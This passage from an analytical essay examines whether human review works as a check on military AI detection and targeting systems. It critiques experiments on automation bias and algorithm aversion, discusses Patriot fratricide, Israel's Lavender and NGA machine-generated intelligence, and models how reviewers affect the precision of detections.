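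That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while the allies flew 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two of eleven engagements. As a share of all sorties, the rate is about 0.005%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the second would probably have approved the system.

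According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill at keeping track of other aircraft had declined.

Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as cases of over-trust in the machine, and they have good evidence that the Army encouraged it. They note that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, which is an error of commission. Jovchevski and colleagues, relying on an earlier paper by Mary Cummings, add that operators complied even though they had seen that some displays were wrong, which would have given them reason for doubt.

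But a reason for doubt is weaker than evidence that the object was a friendly aircraft. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew had about a minute to decide, that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. With so little other information, a careful person with the same training may also have fired. The Defense Science Board says that the data are often insufficient to establish exact causes, so automation bias in the individual operators remains plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that the Army chose an automatic procedure for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

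SpaceNews led its account of the board's summary with Patriot's excessive autonomy, but the board listed the identification system first. It called for repairing that system, improving the links between radars and giving operators more control. More control would have helped the crews little without the other two changes, because they would still have lacked a reliable way to tell a Tornado from a missile.

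## Experiments on military use of machine advice

Few experiments on over-reliance have used soldiers, officer cadets or even civilians doing a military-style task. In those that have, participants deferred to machines less than critics of military AI tend to expect. The percentages are easy to misread as error rates, but most of the researchers counted how often participants changed their answers or approved strikes, and neither is necessarily a mistake.

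### Markers and labels on the picture

Around 2000, the psychologists Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens asked people, some of them soldiers, to search simulated terrain through a head-mounted display that pointed to some of the targets. The pointers helped participants find those targets but made them more likely to miss an unmarked nuclear device in the same scene, even though reporting the device had priority.

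Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues asked university students to judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of an Army training area, with help from an aid that gave its own yes or no answer. The students had high expectations of the aid, but after seeing its mistakes, most preferred to rely on their own answers, even when it had made fewer errors than they had. The aid did not point to a place in the picture, so these experiments can't show whether a marker distracts people from what lies outside it.

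A more recent experiment more closely resembles the use of a detector that draws boxes on live video. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes tests in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger came out of a cabin or walked past a colleague, carrying a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainee aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or let the clip run out. The orders allowed shooting only after a positive identification of hostile intent.

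Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels in the style of Athena AI, an existing military detector. The researchers deliberately made some of these labels wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how often the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the labels had "no real impact" in this setting.

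The estimates are too imprecise to support such a strong claim. The researchers report each effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct decision. For the cabin clips in the sharper footage, the average was 0.84, which corresponds to about 70% correct decisions. The estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true share of correct decisions with correct labels could be from 61% to 78%.

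The comparison between correct and incorrect labels is less precise still. If the design was balanced, the effect of correct labels in these clips, compared with incorrect ones, could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points fewer right decisions to about 18 points more. An effect of either size would matter to an army. In the blurrier version of the same clips, where a label might help most, an average of about 47% of decisions were right, and the range with correct labels is 36% to 64%. All these ranges would be wider if the standard errors were calculated as if each trainee's decisions were independent.

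The trainees were right about 95% of the time on the clips of the stranger walking past a colleague, so correct labels could improve their accuracy very little.

The article suggests that the trainees trusted their own eyes more than the labels. If so, their trust was often misplaced. In the sharper cabin clips, the model's estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. They therefore wrongly shot the stranger in most of these camera clips, so correct labels could have prevented many errors. The published model has a single label effect for both objects, so if labels helped with cameras but not with rifles, it would understate their benefit for cameras.

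The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and they suggest that this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. If correct and incorrect labels were equally common, as seems likely from the design, trainees had little to gain from reading them, so ignoring them would have been sensible. Users of a good detector would have more reason to read its labels.

### Changing a first answer

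The largest experiment used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes this 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

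Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each answer whether it was right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or fully hidden. After their first answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

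Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of changing an answer depended on AI background, Horowitz and Kahn's index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much and well-informed people rely on it about as much as they should.

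The rates alone don't support that interpretation. The best-informed people changed their answers less often than the beginners (16% against 20%), yet the paper treats the beginners' rate as a sign of aversion and the lower rate as appropriate. Distinguishing aversion from good judgment requires knowing how often people should have followed the advice. The main measure counts any change of answer, so it doesn't separate people who abandoned a right answer from those who corrected a wrong one.

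The advice in this experiment was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so it provided no information and deserved no weight. The participants could not have known this, because all they had was a sentence about the adviser's testing that was unrelated to its actual accuracy. Someone told that an algorithm had been through extensive testing might reasonably have followed its advice.

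The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when guessing would have produced 2.5. If people can't tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one, they lose little by changing an answer on advice, and doing so may not show any special deference to machines. Those who did better in practice changed their answers less often. People with a perfect practice score did so in 18% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% of rounds for people who had got every practice round wrong.

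Horowitz and Kahn's later work with cadets gives a reason to doubt one of their earlier arguments for using civilians, that nothing suggests military personnel would do this task differently.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. The paper also gives statistically adjusted rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, which are higher mainly because they use a different denominator.

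All of these rates come from the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to check the advice. The lower pair is calculated over every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right, which lower the rate because they contain no wrong advice to follow. The higher pair covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of them, so its rates are roughly twice as high. Its rates are also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background.

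Even the higher pair includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already wrong, so its advice did not cause the mistake. A stricter measure would be how often participants who were right at first switched to a wrong answer. The paper does not report this number, but the practice scores allow a rough estimate. The cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly and the civilians 52%.

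| Rounds in the denominator | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Only those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice where the first answer was right (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The estimate assumes that first answers in the timed rounds were as good as in practice. They were probably worse, which would make both rates in the last row somewhat higher. The gap between the groups grows in that row because the cadets, who were right more often, had more right answers to lose. The cadets' rates rest on only 20 cases, and the 95% range for their adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1%.

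### The inflated figure for aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. Both percentages are almost certainly too high. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

This analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice, although the paper describes it as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44% of their rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds. The paper's total is 516. The same calculation for the 702 civilians gives about 1,580, and the paper's total is 1,592. If the researchers had kept only the contradictions, the totals should have been about half as large.

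A cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, because the answer had not changed.

This would explain the high figures. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the paper's count of 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected right advice in 89% of those 258 rounds. But if their first answers were as accurate as during practice, they were already right in about 200 of them. That leaves about 60 rounds in which they could have rejected right advice, so the true figure is at most about 12% of all rounds. For the civilians, the same reasoning gives at most about 24%. Any group that rarely changes its answers would score a little under 50% on the paper's measure, so the similarity between the two published figures is not informative.

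Participants did not treat advice from a machine worse than the same advice from a person, so even a corrected count would not show an aversion to algorithms in particular. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, and the civilians did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Most people in both groups kept their first answer whoever advised them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

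The paper reports inconsistent rates of switching answers after advice. In its summary tables, cadets changed 14% of their answers and civilians 23%, but the text gives overall rates of 6.5% and 11.6%. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer, would lower the table rates only to about 12% and 20%. The rates in the text may cover only some rounds or changes, but the paper does not specify which. In both versions the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians, so the relative difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's rate.

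### Training, skill or something else

Even if the cadets were harder to mislead, the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues favour the cadets' military education and training in AI as the explanation, but concede that they cannot prove it. An obvious alternative is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, since someone who can see that an aircraft has the wrong tail can reject bad advice about it without any training in AI.

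The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice, but this does not rule out an effect of skill. Skilled people start with the right answer more often, so they have more chances to switch to a wrong one, but they are less likely to switch each time. These two effects could cancel out in an analysis that includes every round with wrong advice.

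AI background also had no significant effect in the same analysis. If knowledge of AI had made the cadets more resistant, the better-informed participants in each group would probably have followed less wrong advice. The test was imperfect because it looked for a steady rise or fall, while the paper's theory predicts a curve. Still, the result leaves the explanation preferred in the paper with little support.

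The groups differed in other ways. The cadets attended an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The cadets were invited through a compulsory course, and the 45% who volunteered received a small bonus towards their course mark.

The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the cadets answered after, so the cadets had lived through a period of AI use that the civilians had not. The paper argues that this doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and because the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But it also attributes part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. An experiment that randomly gave AI training to some cadets and not to others would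 avoid all of these problems.

The paper's other evidence that the cadets' trust was well judged is that they considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, whereas the civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, but this is not evidence of calibrated trust, because the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

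Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further than the paper, presenting the result as an effect of training and describing the errors as trusting a mistaken chatbot. The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and the advice was a one-line message about an aircraft. Horowitz was more cautious about generalizing the result, telling Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

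### Approving a strike

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system that the Israeli military uses in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

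Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his article nor the abstract gives the size of the gap.

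Officers who approve fewer strikes when a machine proposes them may be deciding more accurately or less accurately. In an invented example, officers consider 100 proposed strikes, 30 of which rest on a misidentification. They approve 80 when the proposals come from human analysts and 70 when the same proposals come from a machine. Distrust of the machine has prevented 10 wrongful strikes if the 10 additional refusals all concern misidentified targets, but has left 10 real threats in place if they all concern correctly identified ones.

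Approval also depends on more than what an officer believes about the target. An officer may be sure that a building is a weapons store and still refuse to bomb it because of the families next door. The source of the information mattered most in the cases with high collateral damage, where a mistake would be hardest to justify. Participants may have wanted stronger evidence before risking many civilian lives, or they may have wanted someone else to share the responsibility. Seeking stronger evidence could improve decisions, but sharing responsibility would not make the identification more reliable.

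The researchers could call the lower approval rate aversion in the strict sense only if they showed that the machine deserved as much trust as the officers. Participants could reasonably suspect that an intelligence officer had checked things that the software had not. This explanation fits the finding that more detail closed the gap, because who compiled the information matters less when it is more detailed.

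The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. Comparing two sources can show whether people favour one of them, but people who approved nearly everything from both would show no difference. A test of automation bias needs wrong recommendations, along with evidence that would let a careful officer discover the error. The results are still valuable evidence against the common claim that military personnel defer to a recommendation because it comes from a machine. If that tendency were strong and general, 2,015 people in two experiments should have shown at least some sign of it.

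The setting was also calmer than a wartime headquarters. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Survey participants have no commander waiting for targets, and nobody dies if they approve the wrong one. They may also know about the public criticism of Lavender and want to appear careful.

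### Text analysis, attitudes and the missing analysts

Two other lines of work are relevant but do not test reliance on detections. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (2025), Nitzl and colleagues gave 30 participants an analysis task under time pressure, based on written material. Participants who had AI tools for searching and summarising text and picking out names produced clearly better assessments than those without. They were no more confident in their conclusions, so the tools did not seem to make them overconfident. But the experiment measured whether AI helped with reading, and summaries can help people on average even if they miss a false statement in one.

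Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed military attitudes to AI, most recently in 2025. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and supervise it. The cadets in their own study had similarly mixed views. They were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than the civilians, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people. Such answers are a weak guide to behaviour, since attitudes to AI had no significant relationship with following wrong advice in the aircraft experiment.

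No published experiment appears to have tested working imagery analysts with output from a detector they use on the job. The 2024 comparison for Maven compared analysts with the software but did not measure how well they worked with it or how many of its errors they caught. The armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them, since a headquarters uses analysts and software together. Outsiders have to rely on experiments on cadets and survey respondents instead.

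### What carries over to operations

The table compares the recent experiments with the job of an analyst who checks detections.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers counted | What is missing for the analyst's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 civilians | Changed answers | Skill: most participants did little better than guessing |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Changes to a wrong answer | A label that is on the image from the start |
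| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approved strikes | A known right answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | Labels that are usually right, and enough decisions to detect a moderate effect |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 30 people | Quality of written assessments | Imagery, and a count of AI errors caught |

The order of events is probably the main obstacle to applying the cadets' result to Maven. The cadets looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before they received any advice. Maven's display already shows the box when the analyst opens the image, so the analyst may never form a separate opinion that could conflict with it. Someone who has just answered "friendly" also has a reason to defend that answer. Having to answer first may therefore partly explain why the cadets seldom followed wrong advice.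 If so, analysts who see the label first would do worse. The Australian experiment showed labels and pictures together, but it was too small to settle the question.

The experiments were also too short to create the conditions that cause most concern. The aircraft task had ten rounds and the Australian one had twelve, and the advice was often wrong. Complacency is more likely to develop over weeks of work with a detector that is nearly always right. Volume also matters, which Shereshevsky illustrates by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Personnel who scrutinise a handful of strikes in a survey may be less careful when they have to review 50 proposals a day.

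Recent work includes almost nothing on errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues point out that participants in the aircraft task had no opportunity to make them. The older experiments with head-mounted displays remain more relevant to these errors than anything published since.

Some findings are more likely to hold outside the laboratory. People who are good at a recognition task seem to depend less on advice about it, which suggests that teaching analysts to recognise vehicles could protect them from over-reliance at least as well as teaching them about AI. The experiments don't prove this, because none of them varied skill independently of everything else. Users also respond to claims about a system's testing, even uninformative ones. If a headquarters tells its analysts that a detector has been accredited or extensively tested, they may well accept more of its labels, including in places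 where nobody has measured its error rate.

These experiments do not show that military users approve whatever a machine proposes, at least when they have time to look for themselves and only a few decisions to make. The claim that they are too sceptical is based largely on an inflated count in one study and on approval rates in another that had no right answers to check them against. None of the percentages can be taken as the share of a detector's errors that a particular team of analysts will catch during a long wartime shift.

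## When human validation works as a check

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They disputed a response that armed forces often give to concerns about detection errors, which is that a person reviews each detection before anyone acts on it. According to this argument, if the reviewer rejects the false detections, the detector's errors only take up the reviewer's time.

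The argument holds only if the reviewer

- has evidence that the software did not use,
- has time to examine it,
- can tell right detections from wrong ones on that evidence,
- does not make mistakes on the same cases as the software, and
- can reject a detection without being punished for it.

### Evidence and time

A reviewer who opens only the frame that the detector searched sees the same pixels, but may still be able to tell that a detection is only a shadow, because people know things about sheds, sunlight and farm work that the detector never learned. Studying the frame for longer won't show who is driving a truck or what a three-pixel blur is carrying. The reviewer needs other evidence for that, such as video from the previous hour, a heat image, an intercepted call or advice from a colleague who knows the village. The detector's confidence score adds no further evidence, and neither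 does a database entry that an analyst created by accepting the same detection.

Finding other evidence takes time. A person who spends 20 seconds on each item can see whether a box sits on a truck, and gets through 1,000 items in less than six hours. Tracing the reports about the truck back to their sensors, looking at older images and telephoning someone may be possible in half an hour, but at that rate 1,000 items take 500 hours. When a headquarters reports that a person checked a target, it could mean either kind of check.

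Hurrying also causes mistakes when all the evidence is on the screen. In a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists missed something important in 10% of scans at their normal speed and in 27% when they read twice as fast. The size of the increase is uncertain because the study had only 60 readings at each speed.

### What a review does to precision

In the hypothetical search of 10,000 tiles, the detector raised 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, and missed 10 launchers. Suppose a reviewer checks all 288 alarms and passes 95% of the correct ones. The table shows the average result if the reviewer also passes 20% of the false ones, and the average result if the reviewer passes 60% of them.

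| | No review | Reviewer passes 20% of false alarms | Reviewer passes 60% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections passed | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| False alarms passed | 198 | 39.6 | 118.8 |
| Precision | 31% | 68% | 42% |
| Launchers missed or rejected | 10 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

Even after the better review, nearly a third of the detections that go forward are wrong. Neither review recovers any of the 10 launchers the software missed, and both discard a few that it had found.

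The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of correct detections for each wrong one. If the reviewer passes a share *t* of the correct detections and a share *f* of the false ones, then

odds after review = odds before review × *t*/*f*.

Before review, the detections include 90 launchers and 198 false alarms, so the odds that a detection is right are about 0.45 to 1. The better reviewer passes 95% of the launchers and 20% of the false alarms, which multiplies the odds by 95/20 to about 2.2 to 1, so 68% of the approved detections are right. A reviewer who passes everything leaves the odds unchanged. If a commander wanted 95% of the approved detections to be right, the odds would have to rise to 19 to 1, and a reviewer who still passed 95% of the launchers could pass only 4 or 5 of the 198 false alarms.

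The starting odds also depend on the base rate. In the quieter region, with 10 launchers in 10,000 tiles, the better reviewer receives 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. Only about 18% of the detections that pass review are right, although the reviewer performs as well as before. So a headquarters can't assume that reviewed detections will be as reliable in a quiet sector as they were in a busy one.

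### Mistakes that the reviewer and the detector share

The share of false alarms that a reviewer passes depends on the detector as well as the reviewer. Suppose an analyst never mistakes a shadow or a rock for a launcher, but passes nine in ten lorries carrying a long load under a tarpaulin. If 44 of the 198 false alarms are such lorries and the rest are shadows and rocks, the analyst passes 39.6 of them on average, or 20%. If 132 are lorries, the same analyst passes 118.8, or 60%.

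An army could therefore measure its analysts' error rate at 20%, buy a detector that no longer confuses shadows with vehicles, and find the rate much higher the following month. To predict how useful a review will be, evaluators have to test reviewers on the detector's actual errors. A general recognition test, with equal numbers of launchers and ordinary scenes, would make the analyst in this example look almost perfect.

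The same problem arises when the enemy builds decoys to fool people as well as software, or when the intelligence record is out of date. A reviewer who checks a building against that same outdated record that put it on the list will confirm it every time.

### Whether a reviewer can say no

Reviewers can notice an error and still approve the detection. An analyst who rejects a real launcher may have to explain the decision after the launcher fires, but one who accepts an ordinary truck as a launcher will probably never hear about it, because the damage report will record a destroyed vehicle. An analyst who responds to these incentives will accept doubtful detections.

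A quota makes this worse. If a headquarters expects 150 approved targets from the 288 alarms, reviewers can meet the quota only by approving at least 60 false alarms, because only 90 launchers are present. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem who has worked with the Israeli government on targeting, told NPR that pressure makes analysts more likely to accept a machine's recommendations, whether or not they are correct.

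A rejection can also have no effect. When an officer on the Vincennes said that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain raised his hand in response, but the ship still fired its missiles. Petrov, who correctly dismissed the Soviet missile alarm of 1983, said in later interviews that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log.

Armies may discard rejections too. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, examined how Israel used the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other targets, in the 2021 fighting. It found that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Without those records, developers can't train the software on the rejections, and nobody can calculate how often analysts reject a target. If a detector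 is wrong in 30% of its detections and reviewers reject only 1%, the review is failing, but a commander can notice this only if someone counts the rejections.

### Lavender

Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza, is the case critics cite most often as a human check in name only. It was a database of men whom software had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, not an imagery detector. Its errors were therefore about whether a man belonged to either group, which a photograph of him would not settle.

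Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The military approved its wide use after a sample check found that about 90% of the names were correct. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human". According to Abraham, the officers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was a man.

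The 90% figure is the precision measured in the sample. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men would have been wrongly included. It might not hold, because precision falls when users lower the score needed to get onto such a list, and because whether a listing is right depends on who counts as a member. A policeman or a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is harder to classify than a member of a rocket crew. More men were listed than attacked, so 3,700 isn't an estimate of mistaken killings.

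Checking the target's sex could have removed very few of these errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 names are wrong and one of those 10 belongs to a woman. The check removes her name, leaving 90 correct names out of 99, so precision rises from 90% to about 91%.

A shortage of time may only partly explain the 20-second checks, though it is the usual explanation. The shortage was real across the whole list of 37,000 names. Checking them at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 20 people could finish in a long day, while at half an hour each the same team, working ten hours a day, would need three months. But an officer who checks 50 names at 20 seconds each needs only 17 minutes. Officers who did dozens a day could have spent several minutes on each name without filling a shift, unless other duties took up the rest of it. It seems that some of them, or their commanders, had decided that a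 longer check wasn't worth making.

Another officer defended that decision. He told Abraham that nobody wants to invest manpower and time in a junior militant, so "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence". That would make some sense if mistakes about junior targets did little harm, but the officers also said that the military often struck such men at home and, early in the war, accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one of them. If so, a wrong name could kill a whole household, and a low-ranking target needed at least as careful a check as a senior one.

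The Israeli military denies the central claims. It said in 2024 that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently against the legal definitions. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said it assesses the expected civilian harm for each target.

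Later Israeli legal commentary also describes more checking than the officers Abraham interviewed did. According to this commentary, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a target room, and only a commander can decide to use force.

Parts of these accounts are compatible. A directive can require an independent examination while officers in a hurry skip it, and staff in a target room can scrutinise a headquarters building while names of junior militants pass through another channel. Six officers' accounts make it credible that 20-second checks happened, but don't establish how common they were or how long the practice lasted. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long analysts had each record open and how many names they rejected, but it hasn't done so.

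The officer who said that he added nothing described a procedure that gave him no means of disagreeing with the machine. He did not overestimate it, so this may not have been automation bias. His account fits the view of Jovchevski and colleagues that this was wrongful use. The reports could therefore be true even though the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, who had time to consider a few cases, did not defer to the machine.

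### Intelligence that no person reviews

NGA, the satellite imagery agency, circulates some intelligence without a human check. Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, described this practice in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* in June 2025. Each such product has a standard border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth called these products "100 percent machine-generated" and said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know this so that they could ask further questions.

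The label has a grid that distinguishes software that analysed the image from software that only distributed the result. The difference matters because a machine that forwards an analyst's finding adds no new identification error. NGA would not release the template or its wording, so outsiders can't tell how clearly the label shows readers which kind of automation was used. The number of products of each kind isn't public either.

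Whitworth said a person "may" need to double-check the output when it is used for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Reserving human checks for such uses is sensible as a general principle. If software counts trucks in a depot every day and misses about 5% of them every time, the trend is still right, and an analyst's hours are better spent elsewhere.

When the agency publishes a product, it can't know how someone will use it. A count of vehicles at a farm may begin as background. Three weeks later, an officer looking for a missile unit finds it in a database and treats it as a sign that the farm is a military site. The count is now part of a targeting decision, and nobody has checked it. To keep to Whitworth's limit, the military would need a rule requiring a review whenever a product's use changes, and the label would have to stay on every copy and summary. He mentioned neither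 in the remarks that Breaking Defense quotes.

The "machine-generated" label also lacks the number a reader needs most, the software's error rate for that kind of image and place. Without it, commanders who understand the label may still discount good intelligence or accept bad intelligence, depending on how much they trust the software. NGA could measure the rate with little effort by sending a random sample of these products to analysts who haven't seen the software's answer. This would check the software's average performance, but products outside the sample would remain unreviewed.

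### Making reviewers answer first

If the analyst labels an image before seeing the software's label, the software's label can't influence how the analyst reads the image. Several experiments have tested this order, though with civilian tasks.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a computer adviser for choosing healthier ingredients in meals. Some saw the advice at once with an explanation, while others had to decide first, wait or ask for it. The designs that withheld the advice at first reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A headquarters that adopted such a design could expect staff to complain and try to get round it, for example by entering a random first answer.

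Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a different drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not slow their work.

In imagery, an analyst can label a flagged tile before seeing the software's label, but the choice of tile already reveals that the software found something there. To hide this, someone has to mix in tiles without alarms, and the analyst then spends time on ground the software would have let them skip. That time is still useful, because the same tiles serve as a random audit for objects the software missed.

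### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each pass 95% of correct detections and 20% of false ones, make their mistakes independently and must both approve a detection, about 81 correct detections and 8 false ones get through. Precision rises from 68% with one reviewer to 91% with two. However, two reviewers reject about four more real launchers than one does, and checking takes twice the work, or somewhat less if the second reviewer sees only what the first one passed.

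Now suppose that both reviewers have the weakness described above. Neither is fooled by shadows, but each passes nine in ten of the 44 lorries with long loads. About 36 lorries then get past both of them, and precision rises only to 70%. Having them work in separate rooms would make no difference, because both are looking at the same lorries. A second reviewer with a heat sensor, who rejected 80% of the lorries that the first had passed, would bring precision back to 91%. When staff are short, adding a different kind of evidence is therefore more useful than adding another reviewer who relies on the same evidence.

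Breast screening provides the best evidence from practice. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies in which two radiologists read each X-ray and a further opinion settled disagreements. Compared with a single reader, this raised the odds of detecting a cancer by about 8% and lowered the odds of calling a woman back for more tests by about 6%. The computer prompts of that period did not clearly increase detection and led to more recalls. The gain from a second reader was useful but small, far less than if the two readers' errors had been independent. Two people who work side by side may do no better than one, as with the flight crews in experiments by Skitka and Mosier's group.

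### Planted test items

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the machine reveals that the item was a test and records the result. This keeps screeners looking for objects they almost never see and lets their supervisors measure the miss rate.

A military version would plant wrong detections, such as a box labelled "launcher" on a known farm truck, among the real ones. If a reviewer approves 10 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is that 20% of false alarms get through, with a 95% range of about 11% to 33%. Few headquarters know this rate for their own reviews, and there is hardly any other way to measure it quickly during a war.

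Planting errors for reviewers to find has some experimental support. Wolfe and colleagues, whose baggage experiments showed that people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they then became rare. The practice made people more willing to report a target, but no better at distinguishing one from a harmless object. Reviewers who are shown planted errors will therefore probably reject more correct detections too.

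Results from real checkpoints are a reason not to rely on the method alone. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover agents had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some agents hid the items on their bodies, so the attempts tested the whole checkpoint rather than the X-ray screeners.

Planted errors must also resemble the detector's real ones. If the tests are always shadows, reviewers will learn to catch shadows but may still miss other errors. A planted detection that stays in the database is a new misidentification, much like the test scenario that caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979. A planted truck detection could end up on a strike list, so the system has to withdraw each planted item before anyone outside the review can see it.

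### Explanations, training and limits on volume

Explaining the software's answers, for instance with a heat map of the pixels that influenced the label, may not help reviewers as much as many developers hope. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Some heat maps also don't reflect what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in image classifiers with random ones and found that certain kinds of map hardly changed.

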